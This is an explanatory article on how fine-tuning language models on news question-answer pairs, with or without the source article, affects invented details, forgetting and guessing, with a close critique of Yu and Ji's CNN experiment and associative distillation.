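# Why training a language model on news questions and answers makes it invent details, and what including the source article changes

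## Putting news into a language model: the training formats and the errors

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text from patterns it learned from a very large body of earlier text. It doesn't contain news that appeared after its developer gathered that text. One way to add it is to train the finished model a little further on questions and answers that a person or another model has written from recent articles. If the training examples leave out the articles, the model may learn to answer questions about the news fluently, but with details that no article contains.

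### What the model predicts, and where its knowledge stops

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. This is called next-token prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities, so that the tokens that actually came next in the training text become more probable. Facts enter the weights as a by-product. For example, a model that assigns a high probability to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" has in effect stored that fact.

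A language model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model the company released on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that a model may give wrong answers about anything after its cutoff.

These dates are approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's real cutoff can fall a few months after the stated one. A model can also answer as if its cutoff were earlier. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map and found that most models that knew the new map still answered from the old one when a question did not mention the reform. A model that gives an outdated answer may therefore have learned the newer fact,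 but older text on the same subject may outweigh it.

### Why train at all, when the article fits in the prompt?

An alternative is to put the article in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This is called open-book answering, and answering without the article is called closed-book. In open-book answering, the model must read the article again for every new question, and the computation needed to relate each token to every other grows with the square of the text's length. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a document once, turns it into weights and reuses them for any number of questions. The system still answers less accurately than the same model with the document in its prompt.

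A system that answers from the source article must also find the right one. *Data Quality over Capacity* (Figuerola Hurtado, 2026) reports tests on 15 documents in which a standard keyword-ranking method put the right passage first only 53% of the time and in the top five 86% of the time. A model trained on the documents recalled 84.2% of the answers closed-book, against 58.9% for the retrieval system, though the scoring rule favoured the short answers the trained model had learned to give.

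A model can also search for evidence and still answer wrongly. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes a deployed model that searched once, opened no page and confirmed Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on questions about fast-changing facts, the leading systems failed mainly at reasoning over conflicting pages they had already retrieved. In the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, professional journalists assessed more than 3,000 AI answers and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them.

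This is a weaker case against search than it may look. Search raised the overall accuracy of every model that Hu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4, which went from 48.6% to 70.1%. And a model that can be misled by conflicting pages may also be misled by conflicts between new and old facts in its own weights.

### Fine-tuning, and which tokens count

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on example inputs and the outputs it should give. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a training example with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$ it is

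$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}),$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for tokens that carry loss and 0 for tokens that do not. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the formula in essentially this form. If the model assigns the correct next token a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss; at 0.8 it adds about 0.2. Training therefore moves the weights towards whatever makes the counted tokens likelier.

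Setting $m_j$ to 0 is called masking. *Command A* (2025), a report on the model of that name, describes the common practice of masking the prompt and counting only the response in the loss. The model still reads masked tokens and uses them to predict later ones, but the loss does not train it to produce them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for masking the prompt: loss on the prompt wastes training signal, and it may lead the model to memorise prompts. However, a developer who puts a news article in the prompt may want the model to memorise it.

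Masking the prompt is optional and does not always give the best results. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) computed the loss on the instruction tokens as well as the response tokens. In the most favourable case, this more than doubled a model's score on AlpacaEval 1.0, a test of open-ended answers. The gain was largest when long instructions were paired with short outputs, and a training example made of an article and a short answer has the same shape. But their benchmarks measured general skill, not whether the models had learned what the instructions contained.

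Much of this training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

### One news item, four training examples

This section uses an invented news item as its example: "Velmouth closed its swing bridge on Monday after inspectors found a crack in the main bearing. Repairs will last until September." Because the item is invented, the model can't have learned the answer to a question about it from earlier text. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) introduces a dataset of 75 hypothetical news items, partly for this reason. In the table, the training loss is computed on the words in bold.

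| Format | Training example | What the model sees when asked later |
|---|---|---|
| Question, answer | Why did Velmouth close its swing bridge? **Inspectors found a crack in the main bearing.** | The question |
| Article, question, answer | Velmouth closed its swing bridge on Monday after inspectors found a crack in the main bearing. Repairs will last until September. Why did Velmouth close its swing bridge? **Inspectors found a crack in the main bearing.** | The question, if the test is closed-book |
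| Question, article, answer | Why did Velmouth close its swing bridge? **Velmouth closed its swing bridge on Monday after inspectors found a crack in the main bearing. Repairs will last until September. Inspectors found a crack in the main bearing.** | The question; the model then writes out the article before answering |
| Question, with a teacher that saw the article | The student reads: Why did Velmouth close its swing bridge? **Inspectors found a crack in the main bearing.** The teacher reads the article, then the same question and answer. | The question |

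Yu and Ji (2023), in *Information Association for Language Model Updating by Mitigating LM-Logical Discrepancy*, call the question-answer format naïve distillation. A model writes the questions and answers with the article available, but the training examples leave the article out. The model being trained therefore gets an answer such as "a crack in the main bearing" without the text it came from.

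When the article comes before the answer, the layout determines whether the article counts toward the loss. In the table, the article is part of the user's prompt, so it doesn't count. Park and colleagues have the assistant deliver the news in an earlier turn and compute the loss on every token of the assistant's turns, so both the article and the answer count. In both layouts, the article is in the model's context whenever it trains on the answer, but not when it takes a closed-book test.

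Associative distillation, the method Yu and Ji propose, moves the article to after the question. The response opens with a fixed phrase announcing related information, reproduces the article, and then gives the answer after another fixed phrase. The training loss is computed on the whole response. When a user later asks the question, nobody supplies the article, so the model still answers closed-book and has to write the passage from its own weights. During training, the text before the answer is the genuine article, but in use it is the model's recollection, including any mistakes.

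In the last format, a teacher model supplies the training targets for a student model. When only the teacher is given the text, this is called context distillation. The teacher need not be a better model. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the student's own starting weights as the teacher, so the teacher's only advantage is the text. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, the teacher might put 90% on "crack" and 5% on "fault" after "Inspectors found a", and the student learns from both numbers.

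Park and colleagues describe their own question-answer training as a simplified kind of context distillation, which is reasonable because the answers were written by a model that had the news in its context. The difference is that the student in question-answer training gets only the teacher's words, without the probabilities behind them.

Researchers also train on the article alone, with loss on every token. Padmanabhan and colleagues treat this as the standard way to adapt a model to new documents, and it mostly serves as a baseline for other methods.

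### Three errors with one name

Studies of these formats use the word "hallucination" in different ways. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the document does not support, even a true one. *HalluLens* (2025) compares answers with the model's training data as well as its input, and does not count an answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data but is now out of date. This section therefore uses separate names for three outcomes.

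A hallucinated detail is a specific statement that neither the source passage nor the facts support. For example, the trained model might say that Velmouth closed its bridge because a lorry struck it, when nothing supports this. A true statement that the article omits does not count, although it would under the summarisation rule. An outdated answer does not count either. If the bridge was open when the model's original training text ended, the reply that it is open shows that the model has not learned the news.

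Factual forgetting happens when a model fine-tuned on news wrongly answers an unrelated question that it used to get right. For example, it names Canberra as Australia's capital before fine-tuning and Sydney afterwards. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reserve the word "hallucination" for this kind of error. Because one correct answer before fine-tuning may have been luck, they test forgetting on facts that the model had stated correctly under all of several different prompts.

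The model also guesses when it is asked for a fact that it never saw in any text. Asked who designed the Velmouth bridge, it gives a name instead of saying that it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as a plausible guess made instead of admitting uncertainty, and they blame training and tests that reward guessing. Fine-tuning can make a model guess more or less often. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared models that differed only in how their training data answered questions beyond their knowledge. As test questions became less familiar, models trained on substantive answers to such questions gave more wrong answers, while models trained on "I don't know" gave that response more often.

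A guess and a hallucinated detail can look identical on the page, but they differ in whether the training material contained the answer. The model had a chance to learn the cause of the bridge closure because it was in the article, while the designer's name did not appear anywhere in the training material.

A method can improve one of these outcomes without improving another, or while making it worse. Kaplan and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of familiar and new facts, then tested it on old facts that it had known before and that were not in the training set. Its accuracy on these was 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93.1% when they updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. But with only those layers updated, the model learned 1.0% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning, so the method is useless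 for teaching news.

Yu and Ji report the opposite pattern. Having the model write out the article before answering, instead of training it on question-answer pairs alone, raised its score on the news from 0.449 to 0.568 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on older material fell from 0.707 to 0.691, little more than the variation between runs. The older material was 300 paraphrased examples from the model's earlier instruction training, so that score is at best a rough measure of factual forgetting. Neither score measures whether the model would answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, such as who designed a bridge.

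## The CNN News experiment: training on answers without the articles

Yu and Ji gave naïve distillation its name while looking for a way to let a model update itself from raw news articles, with no person first reducing the articles to a list of facts. They posted a first version of the paper in May 2023 and published the final one in November 2024 at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning. Their standard for a successful update is that the new model, whatever the question, should respond as the old model would if it knew the news:

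$$P(r \mid i, A') = P(r \mid i, A, T).$$

Here $A$ is the old model, $A'$ the updated one, $i$ a question, $r$ a response and $T$ the news. Naïve distillation aims for this by training the updated model to imitate answers that the old model gave with the article in its context.

### The articles, the questions and the models

The experiment starts from LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in February 2023. Yu and Ji first trained it to follow instructions, using two public collections of example instructions and responses, and called the result Base. They then randomly picked 50 articles from news they had collected from CNN's website, all from March and April 2023.

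Base generated its own training data. It was given an article and prompted to write at least five questions about details in the text, without pronouns, so that each question would make sense alone. A second prompt gave Base the article again with one of the questions and asked for an answer, or "None" if the article did not contain one. Yu and Ji dropped the "None" pairs and any answer containing a string of more than 30 characters, a sign that the model had produced gibberish. They don't describe checking the remaining answers against the articles. The training answers therefore depend on how well a small model interpreted each article, and some contain little information. In one printed example, the question is how Bayern Munich has changed since Thomas Tuchel took over as manager. The answer is that the club is back at the top of the league and that Tuchel is in charge, but the second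 point was already in the question.

For the test, GPT-4 wrote 301 questions and reference answers, about six per article, also with the articles in view. Since different models wrote the training and test questions, a test question may ask for a fact that no training pair contains. A model trained only on the pairs can only guess at such a fact. Yu and Ji do not report how many test questions are of this kind, although that number limits how well naïve distillation could do here.

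They compared three ways of training Base further:

- The Fact model trained on the text of the articles.
- The Naïve model trained on the question-answer pairs and never on the articles. The loss counted only the answer tokens.
- The Fact+Naïve model trained on both, as separate examples.

All three also kept training on old instruction examples to guard against forgetting, a technique called replay. Training drew on each source equally often, so about half of the Naïve model's training examples had nothing to do with the news. Yu and Ji ran each method with three random seeds and report the averages.

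### Officer Wilt's surgery

On 10 April 2023 a gunman killed five people at a bank in Louisville and shot a police officer, Nickolas Wilt, in the head. CNN (2023) reported that Wilt had had brain surgery and was sedated. The mayor said Wilt's condition was serious, and a fire chief who knew him expected a long recovery. The passage Yu and Ji quote from their training article closely matches this report.

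One test question is about Officer Nickolas Wilt's current condition and recovery. The Naïve model answered that he is in serious condition in hospital and faces a long recovery after surgery to remove his right arm, which was injured in the attack. Wilt had brain surgery, and no report describes him losing an arm, so the model hallucinated the amputation.

Yu and Ji take the answer as a sign that the model fell back on what it had learned before the news, but parts of the answer don't fit that reading. The question gives only the officer's surname, yet the answer includes his first name, "Nickolas", spelled correctly. LLaMA-7B came out two months before the shooting, so the model almost certainly learned the first name from the training pairs. The surgery, the serious condition and the long road are also in the article, although a model could guess all three about any badly wounded officer.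 The Naïve model had learned something about Wilt, but it either hadn't learned what kind of surgery he had or failed to use it.

The model may have drawn the detail about the arm from prior knowledge, since many news stories describe surgery on a wounded limb. It may instead have merged two men, because the CNN report also mentions another officer, who was in hospital with an injured elbow. Yu and Ji do not consider this possibility. Base may also have misread the article when it wrote the training answers, and the Naïve model then learned the mistake. The training pairs for this article would at least narrow down the explanations, but the paper doesn't print them.

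The authors' comment on the case contains an error. They note that a part of the answer they left out mentions bank attacks in Kentucky and Georgia, "while this incident happens in Louisville", and conclude that the model was drawing on existing information. Louisville is in Kentucky, so that part of the answer is correct. Georgia, however, does not appear in the CNN report, and the model may have taken it from prior knowledge or from another of the 50 articles.

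A more basic limit is that the example can't show whether the training caused the invention or merely failed to prevent it. Yu and Ji print the Naïve model's answer beside the answer from their own method, which correctly mentions brain surgery, but they don't print Base's. Base had no information about Wilt and might have invented an injury too. Judging whether such answers are typical requires the scores for the whole test.

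### What UniEval measures

Yu and Ji scored the answers with UniEval, an automatic evaluator introduced by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*. Ji is an author of both papers. UniEval is itself a language model. It reads a claim and a document along with the question "Is this claim consistent with the document?", and the score depends on the probabilities it assigns to the two possible replies:

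$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If the text has several sentences, UniEval scores each one separately and takes the mean.

Its developers had too few human ratings to train on, so they made their own examples. They used genuine summaries of news articles as consistent claims and made inconsistent ones by replacing words with their opposites, changing numbers, swapping names or cutting out parts of sentences. On a standard set of summaries, the evaluator's consistency scores have a rank correlation of 0.446 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was better than the other methods they tested, but still too weak to read much into the score of a single answer.

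Yu and Ji apply UniEval twice to each answer. Answer consistency compares the answer with GPT-4's reference answer, and context consistency compares it with the whole article. They added the comparison with the article because reference answers can be very short, so a fuller answer loses points for true details that the reference omits. They liken answer consistency to precision and context consistency to recall, and combine the two into an F1 score. The comparison with recall is doubtful, because recall would measure how much of the required information an answer contains, whereas context consistency measures how much of the answer the article supports. For example, a reply that Officer Wilt was in a shootout at a bank should score high on context consistency because the article supports all of it, even though the reply omits his condition.

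Neither score is the share of questions answered correctly. For example, the Naïve model's answer about Wilt has two sentences. If UniEval gave 0.1 to the one that mentions the arm and 0.9 to the one about his serious condition, the answer would score 0.5, even though it is wrong on the point that matters most.

This helps to explain why Base has an answer consistency of 0.399 even though it had read none of the news. Part of that score may reflect real knowledge, since Yu and Ji describe no step that removed CNN questions Base could already answer. Much of the rest may be partial credit for vague or half-right answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, used stricter grading in a similar experiment with 128 Japanese news articles and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model judged each answer right or wrong, and any missing or mistaken name, number or date made it wrong. Their model scored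 0.02 before training.

### Little learning, and no measured rise in invention

The table gives scores on the CNN articles, except in the last column, which gives the score on the older instruction material. Any ± figure is the spread Yu and Ji report with their three-seed averages.

| Model | Trained further on | Answer consistency | Context consistency | Older material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.699 |
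| Fact | Articles | 0.426 ± 0.014 | 0.516 ± 0.008 | 0.702 ± 0.014 |
| Naïve | Question-answer pairs | 0.409 ± 0.017 | 0.499 ± 0.005 | 0.707 ± 0.012 |
| Fact+Naïve | Both | 0.421 ± 0.008 | 0.538 ± 0.002 | 0.713 ± 0.018 |

Training on the question-answer pairs raised answer consistency by 0.010, which is less than the spread between runs. Adding the articles hardly helped, and Fact+Naïve scored about the same as Fact. A model of this size could answer at least some of the questions, since Yu and Ji's own method, in which the model writes out the article before answering, reached 0.480. But as far as we can tell from the reference answers, the Naïve model learned very little of the news.

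That finding is different from a rise in invented details. If naïve distillation had made the model invent more, we would expect the articles to support less of what it wrote. Context consistency, the study's closest measure of this, rose from 0.460 to 0.499. This average could hide a mixed result, because the Naïve model may have answered some questions better and others with more elaborate falsehoods. UniEval may well miss a wrong body part in an otherwise accurate sentence, too. Settling the question would require counting the unsupported statements in the answers before and after training, which Yu and Ji did not do. Their direct evidence of invention is the answer about Officer Wilt.

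On other questions, naïve distillation did somewhat better. Yu and Ji repeated the experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs from Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions paired with passages that human annotators selected. Answer consistency rose from 0.187 for Base to 0.228 for Naïve, 0.235 for Fact and 0.249 for Fact+Naïve. These gains are clearly larger than the spread between runs, which was 0.005 or less. However, Yu and Ji had kept only the questions on which Base scored below 0.5. Almost any other model would look better than Base on questions selected this way, even if it had learned nothing, because it would fail on a slightly different set. Some of the gain is probably due to this selection.

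Context consistency on the Wikipedia questions also rose, from 0.268 for Base to 0.337 for Naïve, and the same caution applies. In both experiments, question-answer pairs seem to teach a model a little of the new material, but unreliably.

### The explanation: two routes to the same answer

Yu and Ji attribute the failure to the difference between how likely a statement is to be true and how likely it is to come next in a text. If Tom is from New York, he is certainly from the US. But a text that says he is from New York will rarely go on to say he is from the US, because the reader would learn nothing from it. A language model learns which texts tend to follow which, so it may assign a low probability to a sentence that follows logically from the one before. Yu and Ji call this the LM-logical discrepancy, and they think it explains why a model can learn a news story and still not apply it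 to a question about the same events.

They then look at what naïve distillation optimises. The loss is

$$L_{\text{nd}} = \mathbb{E}_{(i,r) \sim P(\cdot \mid A,\,T)}\left[-\log P(r \mid i, A')\right].$$

The expectation averages the ordinary fine-tuning loss, shown in brackets, over question-answer pairs that the old model wrote while it had the news. The news $T$ affects which pairs the new model trains on, but it does not appear in $P(r \mid i, A')$, the probability that training raises. So the new model has to produce the answer from the question alone.

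To see how it might do so, Yu and Ji split that probability in two. With $C$ for the model's prior knowledge, and leaving out $A'$ for brevity,

$$P(r \mid i) = P(r \mid i, T)\,P(T \mid i) + P(r \mid i, C)\,P(C \mid i).$$

$P(T \mid i)$ is the probability that the question leads the model to the news, and $P(r \mid i, T)$ is the probability that the model then gives the right answer. The other product describes the same two steps with prior knowledge in place of the news. For the question about Officer Wilt, the model would draw on the report of brain surgery in the first case and on whatever it already associated with wounded police officers in the second.

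A model that has just finished its original training has seen a great deal of $C$ and none of $T$. Yu and Ji therefore suppose that $P(C \mid i)$ is greater than $P(T \mid i)$ at the start, and infer that training will mostly strengthen the prior-knowledge route. The model gets better at producing the right words for the training questions, but it learns to produce them from old and irrelevant information. On a new question about the same article, that information leads it to a wrong answer.

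Yu and Ji call this preference for old information "exposure bias", a term that normally means something else. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines it as a mismatch between training, where the model predicts each token after correct text, and use, where it predicts each token after its own earlier output, so errors can accumulate as the text gets longer. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that exposure bias in the usual sense is partly responsible for translation systems' hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text. It could also have contributed to the Wilt answer, because once the model had written that the surgery was to remove something of his, it had to name a body part. The survey's term for models that favour what their weights contain over the source text, "parametric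 knowledge bias", is closer to Yu and Ji's meaning, though in a closed-book test the model has no source text.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The split between the news and prior knowledge holds if each answer comes from exactly one of them. Yu and Ji instead assume that the two are independent, which doesn't guarantee this, because independent events can occur together. The formula still works if we treat the source as a hidden variable that is set before the model answers. But the Wilt answer doesn't fit even this version well, because it combines a name from the news with an injury that, on Yu and Ji's account, came from somewhere else.

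A larger difficulty lies in the step from "the model favours prior knowledge" to "training strengthens prior knowledge". Training follows the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the log-probability of the answer fastest. For a sum of two products it is

$$\nabla \log P(r \mid i) = \sum_{Z \in \{T,\,C\}} w_Z \,\nabla \log\big[P(r \mid i, Z)\,P(Z \mid i)\big], \qquad w_Z = \frac{P(r \mid i, Z)\,P(Z \mid i)}{P(r \mid i)}.$$

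The weight $w_Z$ is the share of the update that goes to each route. It depends on the whole product, so a route the model rarely takes can still receive most of the update if it leads to the right answer much more often than other routes do.

Suppose that the news gives the right answer with probability 0.8 and prior knowledge gives it with probability 0.05. If the question leads to the news one time in ten, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the news route gets 64% of the update. Here $P(C \mid i)$ is nine times $P(T \mid i)$, as Yu and Ji suppose, but their conclusion is false. If the question leads to the news one time in a hundred, the news route's share drops to 14% and their conclusion is true. It becomes true when $P(T \mid i)$ falls below about 6%.

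Even at one in a hundred, training would tend to correct the imbalance. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) derived the gradient for a model with the same mathematical structure, which picks a document from a large collection and answers from it. They showed that training raises a document's score whenever that document predicts the right answer better than the collection does on average. For the two routes here, the push towards the news is $w_T - P(T \mid i)$. The table shows this push for three sets of made-up values, all with $P(r \mid i, C)$ at 0.05.

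| $P(T \mid i)$ | $P(r \mid i, T)$ | News route's share of the update | Push towards the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 64% | +0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 14% | +0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 10% | 0 |

In the first two rows, naïve distillation teaches the model to use the news more often, whereas Yu and Ji expect it to neglect the news. This effect disappears only in the last row, where using the news is no better than prior knowledge at producing the answer.

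The last row may well be the realistic one. Yu and Ji measured neither $P(T \mid i)$ nor $P(r \mid i, T)$. One could estimate the second by putting the article in the prompt and reading off the probability of the answer, and a value like 0.8 would not be surprising. But the Naïve model has no article in its prompt and never trained on one, only on a handful of questions and answers per article. Before training, it has no stored report about Officer Wilt for the question to lead to, so there may be no news route to strengthen. Guu and colleagues describe a related "cold-start problem" in their own system. If the documents it finds early on are irrelevant, the part of the model that answers learns to ignore them, and the part that chooses documents then gets no useful signal and can't improve. They avoided this by training the document search separately beforehand, but that fix would have no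 counterpart for a model with no stored document to find.

If that is right, Yu and Ji are correct about where the training effort goes but mistaken about why. The model relies on older material because it has nothing else to work with, not because it passes over the news. It can memorise the training answers and learn to give specific, confident replies to questions of this sort. This explanation is close to behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to imitate answers without having the knowledge behind them.

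The Fact+Naïve model was also trained on the articles, so it partly tests whether their absence caused the problem. If their absence were the whole problem, its answer consistency should be well above the Naïve model's 0.409, but it is 0.421. This supports Yu and Ji, since the news may have been in the weights and the model still did not recall it when asked. However, the Fact model, trained on the articles without the pairs, reached only 0.426, and Yu and Ji do not report whether either model could complete a sentence from the articles. The news may therefore never have been stored in the weights in a usable form.

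Later work suggests that varying the articles' wording helps. Yamamoto and Kawahara gave their model 200 paraphrases of each article instead of repeating the same text. Seven rounds of question-answer training alone had raised the model's score from 0.02 to 0.26. With the paraphrased articles added, its best score was 0.46. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the reference answers to its own, raised that to 0.68. Each score is based on only 100 sampled questions, but the gap between 0.26 and 0.46 is too large for sampling alone to explain.

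## Training the model to write out the article before it answers

The Fact+Naïve model was trained on both the articles and the question-answer pairs, but it answered questions about the news hardly better than a model trained only on the pairs. None of its training examples contained both a question and the matching article. Yu and Ji's own method, associative distillation, combines them by training the model to write out the article after the question, before answering. A later question should then lead the model to reproduce the article from its weights.

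### The training example and its loss

The table shows the parts of a training example in order, using the invented Velmouth story. The loss counts every row except the question.

| Part | Question about the news | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did Velmouth close its swing bridge? | What is the capital of Australia? |
| Opening phrase | The instruction is related to the following information: | The instruction is related to the following information: |
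| Passage | Velmouth closed its swing bridge on Monday after inspectors found a crack in the main bearing. Repairs will last until September. | None |
| Linking phrase | The response to "Why did Velmouth close its swing bridge?" is: | The response to "What is the capital of Australia?" is: |
| Answer | Inspectors found a crack in the main bearing. | Canberra. |

The linking phrase repeats the question because Yu and Ji's hardware held at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a long article could push the original question out of the sequence. They think the repetition may be unnecessary when longer sequences fit.

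Unrelated questions come from the replay material. Their answers begin with "None" instead of an article because Yu and Ji didn't have the original training text behind them. Right after the opening phrase, the model therefore has to write either an article or "None", depending on whether the question is about the news. If it wrongly writes "None", it answers a news question from prior knowledge, and if it wrongly writes an article, it puts irrelevant text before an ordinary answer. Yu and Ji do not report how often either mistake happens.

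"None" does not mean "I don't know". Yu and Ji dropped the questions that Base could not answer from an article, so the training set has no examples in which the model writes out an article and then states that the answer isn't there. If a model trained this way is asked who designed the Velmouth bridge, it may well recall the article correctly and then guess a name.

The loss builds on the two routes in Yu and Ji's analysis, one through the news $T$ and one through prior knowledge $C$. Each training question belongs to one of them, which they write as $Z$:

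$$L_{\text{ctx}} = -\log\big[P(r \mid i, Z)\,P(Z \mid i)\big] \approx -\log P(Z, r \mid i).$$

The approximation lies in what $Z$ means. On the left it is the information itself, which many different texts could express. On the right it is one particular text, the article as CNN printed it. Once $Z$ is a text, the loss splits exactly into two terms:

$$-\log P(Z, r \mid i) = -\log P(Z \mid i) - \log P(r \mid i, Z).$$

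Lowering $-\log P(Z \mid i)$ teaches the model to recall the article from the question, and lowering $-\log P(r \mid i, Z)$ teaches it to answer with the article in context. In naïve distillation, any way of producing the right words lowers the loss. When the model is trained to write out the article first, answering a news question without the article doesn't lower the loss, so the whole update trains the model to recall the article and answer from it. This is true whether or not Yu and Ji are right about why naïve distillation fails.

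Training the model to write out the article first fits a little awkwardly with the argument for doing so, which blames invented details on the gap between what is true and what tends to come next in a text. In effect, the method creates texts in which the article does come next. But the loss can't force the model to use the article once it has written it, because the answer also depends on the question and the model could memorise the training answers.

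Most of the training signal also comes from the article. If the article has 600 tokens and the answer 20, the article makes up about 97% of their combined tokens. Associative distillation therefore mostly trains the model on articles, each preceded by a question. The order matters because placing the article earlier in a training example can stop the model from storing the article's content, which Park, Zhang and Tanaka call contextual shadowing.

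### At test time the model has only the question

In the test, the model has to recall the article from memory, and Yu and Ji score only what follows the linking phrase. A mistake in the recalled article lowers the score only if the answer repeats it, even though a user who saw the full output would read the mistake either way.

Writing out the article before answering weakens one reason for training on news, which was to avoid processing the article again for every question. A model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its own tokens one by one, so recalling a long article takes longer than reading it. The method still avoids the search for the right article.

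### A gain on news, and almost none on Wikipedia

The table compares the answer and context consistency of associative distillation with those of the two earlier methods that used question-answer pairs.

| Model | CNN News: answer | CNN News: context | Wikipedia: answer | Wikipedia: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 0.409 ± 0.017 | 0.499 ± 0.005 | 0.228 ± 0.003 | 0.337 ± 0.006 |
| Fact+Naïve | 0.421 ± 0.008 | 0.538 ± 0.002 | 0.249 ± 0.001 | 0.371 ± 0.009 |
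| Associative | 0.480 ± 0.003 | 0.695 ± 0.034 | 0.256 ± 0.023 | 0.380 ± 0.013 |

Associative distillation beats both methods on the news by much more than the spread between runs. On the Wikipedia paragraphs from Natural Questions, it beats Fact+Naïve by 0.007 in answer consistency and 0.009 in context consistency, which is within the spread. The abstract's "up to 0.16" matches the gain over Fact+Naïve in context consistency on CNN News, where the gain in answer consistency is 0.059.

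Yu and Ji don't explain the difference between the two datasets, but size may be one reason. The news set has 50 articles, while the Wikipedia set seems to have about 1,290 paragraphs, judging by a later experiment that kept one question per paragraph. A model that must pick one passage out of 1,290 has more chances to recall the wrong one. If size is the reason, the method would probably work less well in a real update, which would involve far more than 50 articles.

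The comparison with Fact+Naïve is the most informative in the study because both models had access to the same articles and question-answer pairs. The gain on news therefore can't come from including the articles alone. It most likely comes from joining question and article in one example. But the associative format repeats an article for every question about it, and Yu and Ji do not report how many times each model saw each article. The associative model also writes a long passage before it answers, while the others answer at once. Asking Fact+Naïve to write out the relevant article first would have shown how much of the gain depends on the special training.

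It is harder to tell whether the model invents less. Its correct answer about Officer Wilt contains the words "after undergoing brain surgery following a shootout in a bank", copied exactly from the article. Copying works well there, but a copied sentence can raise context consistency even when it doesn't answer the question. A large rise in context consistency with a smaller rise in answer consistency could therefore mean fewer inventions, more copying or both. Yu and Ji did not count hallucinated details here either, and they print only one output from the method, the Wilt answer.

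They also leave out Base's score with the article in its prompt. Without that score to compare with 0.480, we can't say how much of the possible improvement the method achieved. All of the results come from one model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards.

### The Bayern Munich example

The only news example that Yu and Ji print from the training data raises a doubt about the data. The question is about Bayern Munich under Thomas Tuchel, and the answer is that the club is back at the top of the league. In the associative version, the passage between the question and the answer begins with Manchester City manager Pep Guardiola saying that his team will not take its quarterfinal against Bayern for granted.

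Nothing in the visible part of the passage supports that answer. Yu and Ji cut the article short with an ellipsis, so the omitted text may support it, and a match preview could easily mention both Tuchel and the league table. If the full article doesn't support the answer, the example teaches the model to write out an article and then state something the article does not contain, which would be the same fault as in naïve distillation. Yu and Ji could have used UniEval to check the training answers roughly against the articles.

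Even if the article does support the answer, its link to the question can be indirect. Here the question is about Bayern and Tuchel, but the model has to begin with a different club and manager. Much of the difficulty is in getting these opening words right, because each sentence of the article then helps the model recall the next. If it starts on the wrong article, it may continue just as fluently.

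### Old material and a second update

Replay kept the score on older material close to Base's, at 0.691 compared with 0.699. When Yu and Ji left replay out, the score fell to 0.549. Using 240 replay examples, none of which overlapped with the test questions, was enough to bring it back to 0.695, and more examples made no clear difference.

Yu and Ji also updated one model twice, first with the Wikipedia paragraphs and then with the news. For the second stage, they kept only questions from the first stage and had the model answer them again. Since the model writes out a paragraph before each answer, it regenerated its own replay text, which cut the stored material from 919,624 tokens to 21,124. After the news update, answer consistency on the Wikipedia questions fell from 0.256 to 0.244 and context consistency from 0.380 to 0.366. These losses are small, but the Wikipedia gains over Base were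 also modest. The regenerated paragraphs may also contain errors, which the model is then trained on as if they were correct. Two stages are too few to show whether such errors build up.

### Why recalling text first can help

Other researchers had already tried having models recall text before answering questions about facts from their original training. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a handful of questions, each with a relevant passage, and then had them write their own passage before answering a new question. They compare this to a student who has to give the tenth decimal of pi. Few textbooks state that digit directly, but many print the first digits of pi, so the student can write those out and read off the answer.

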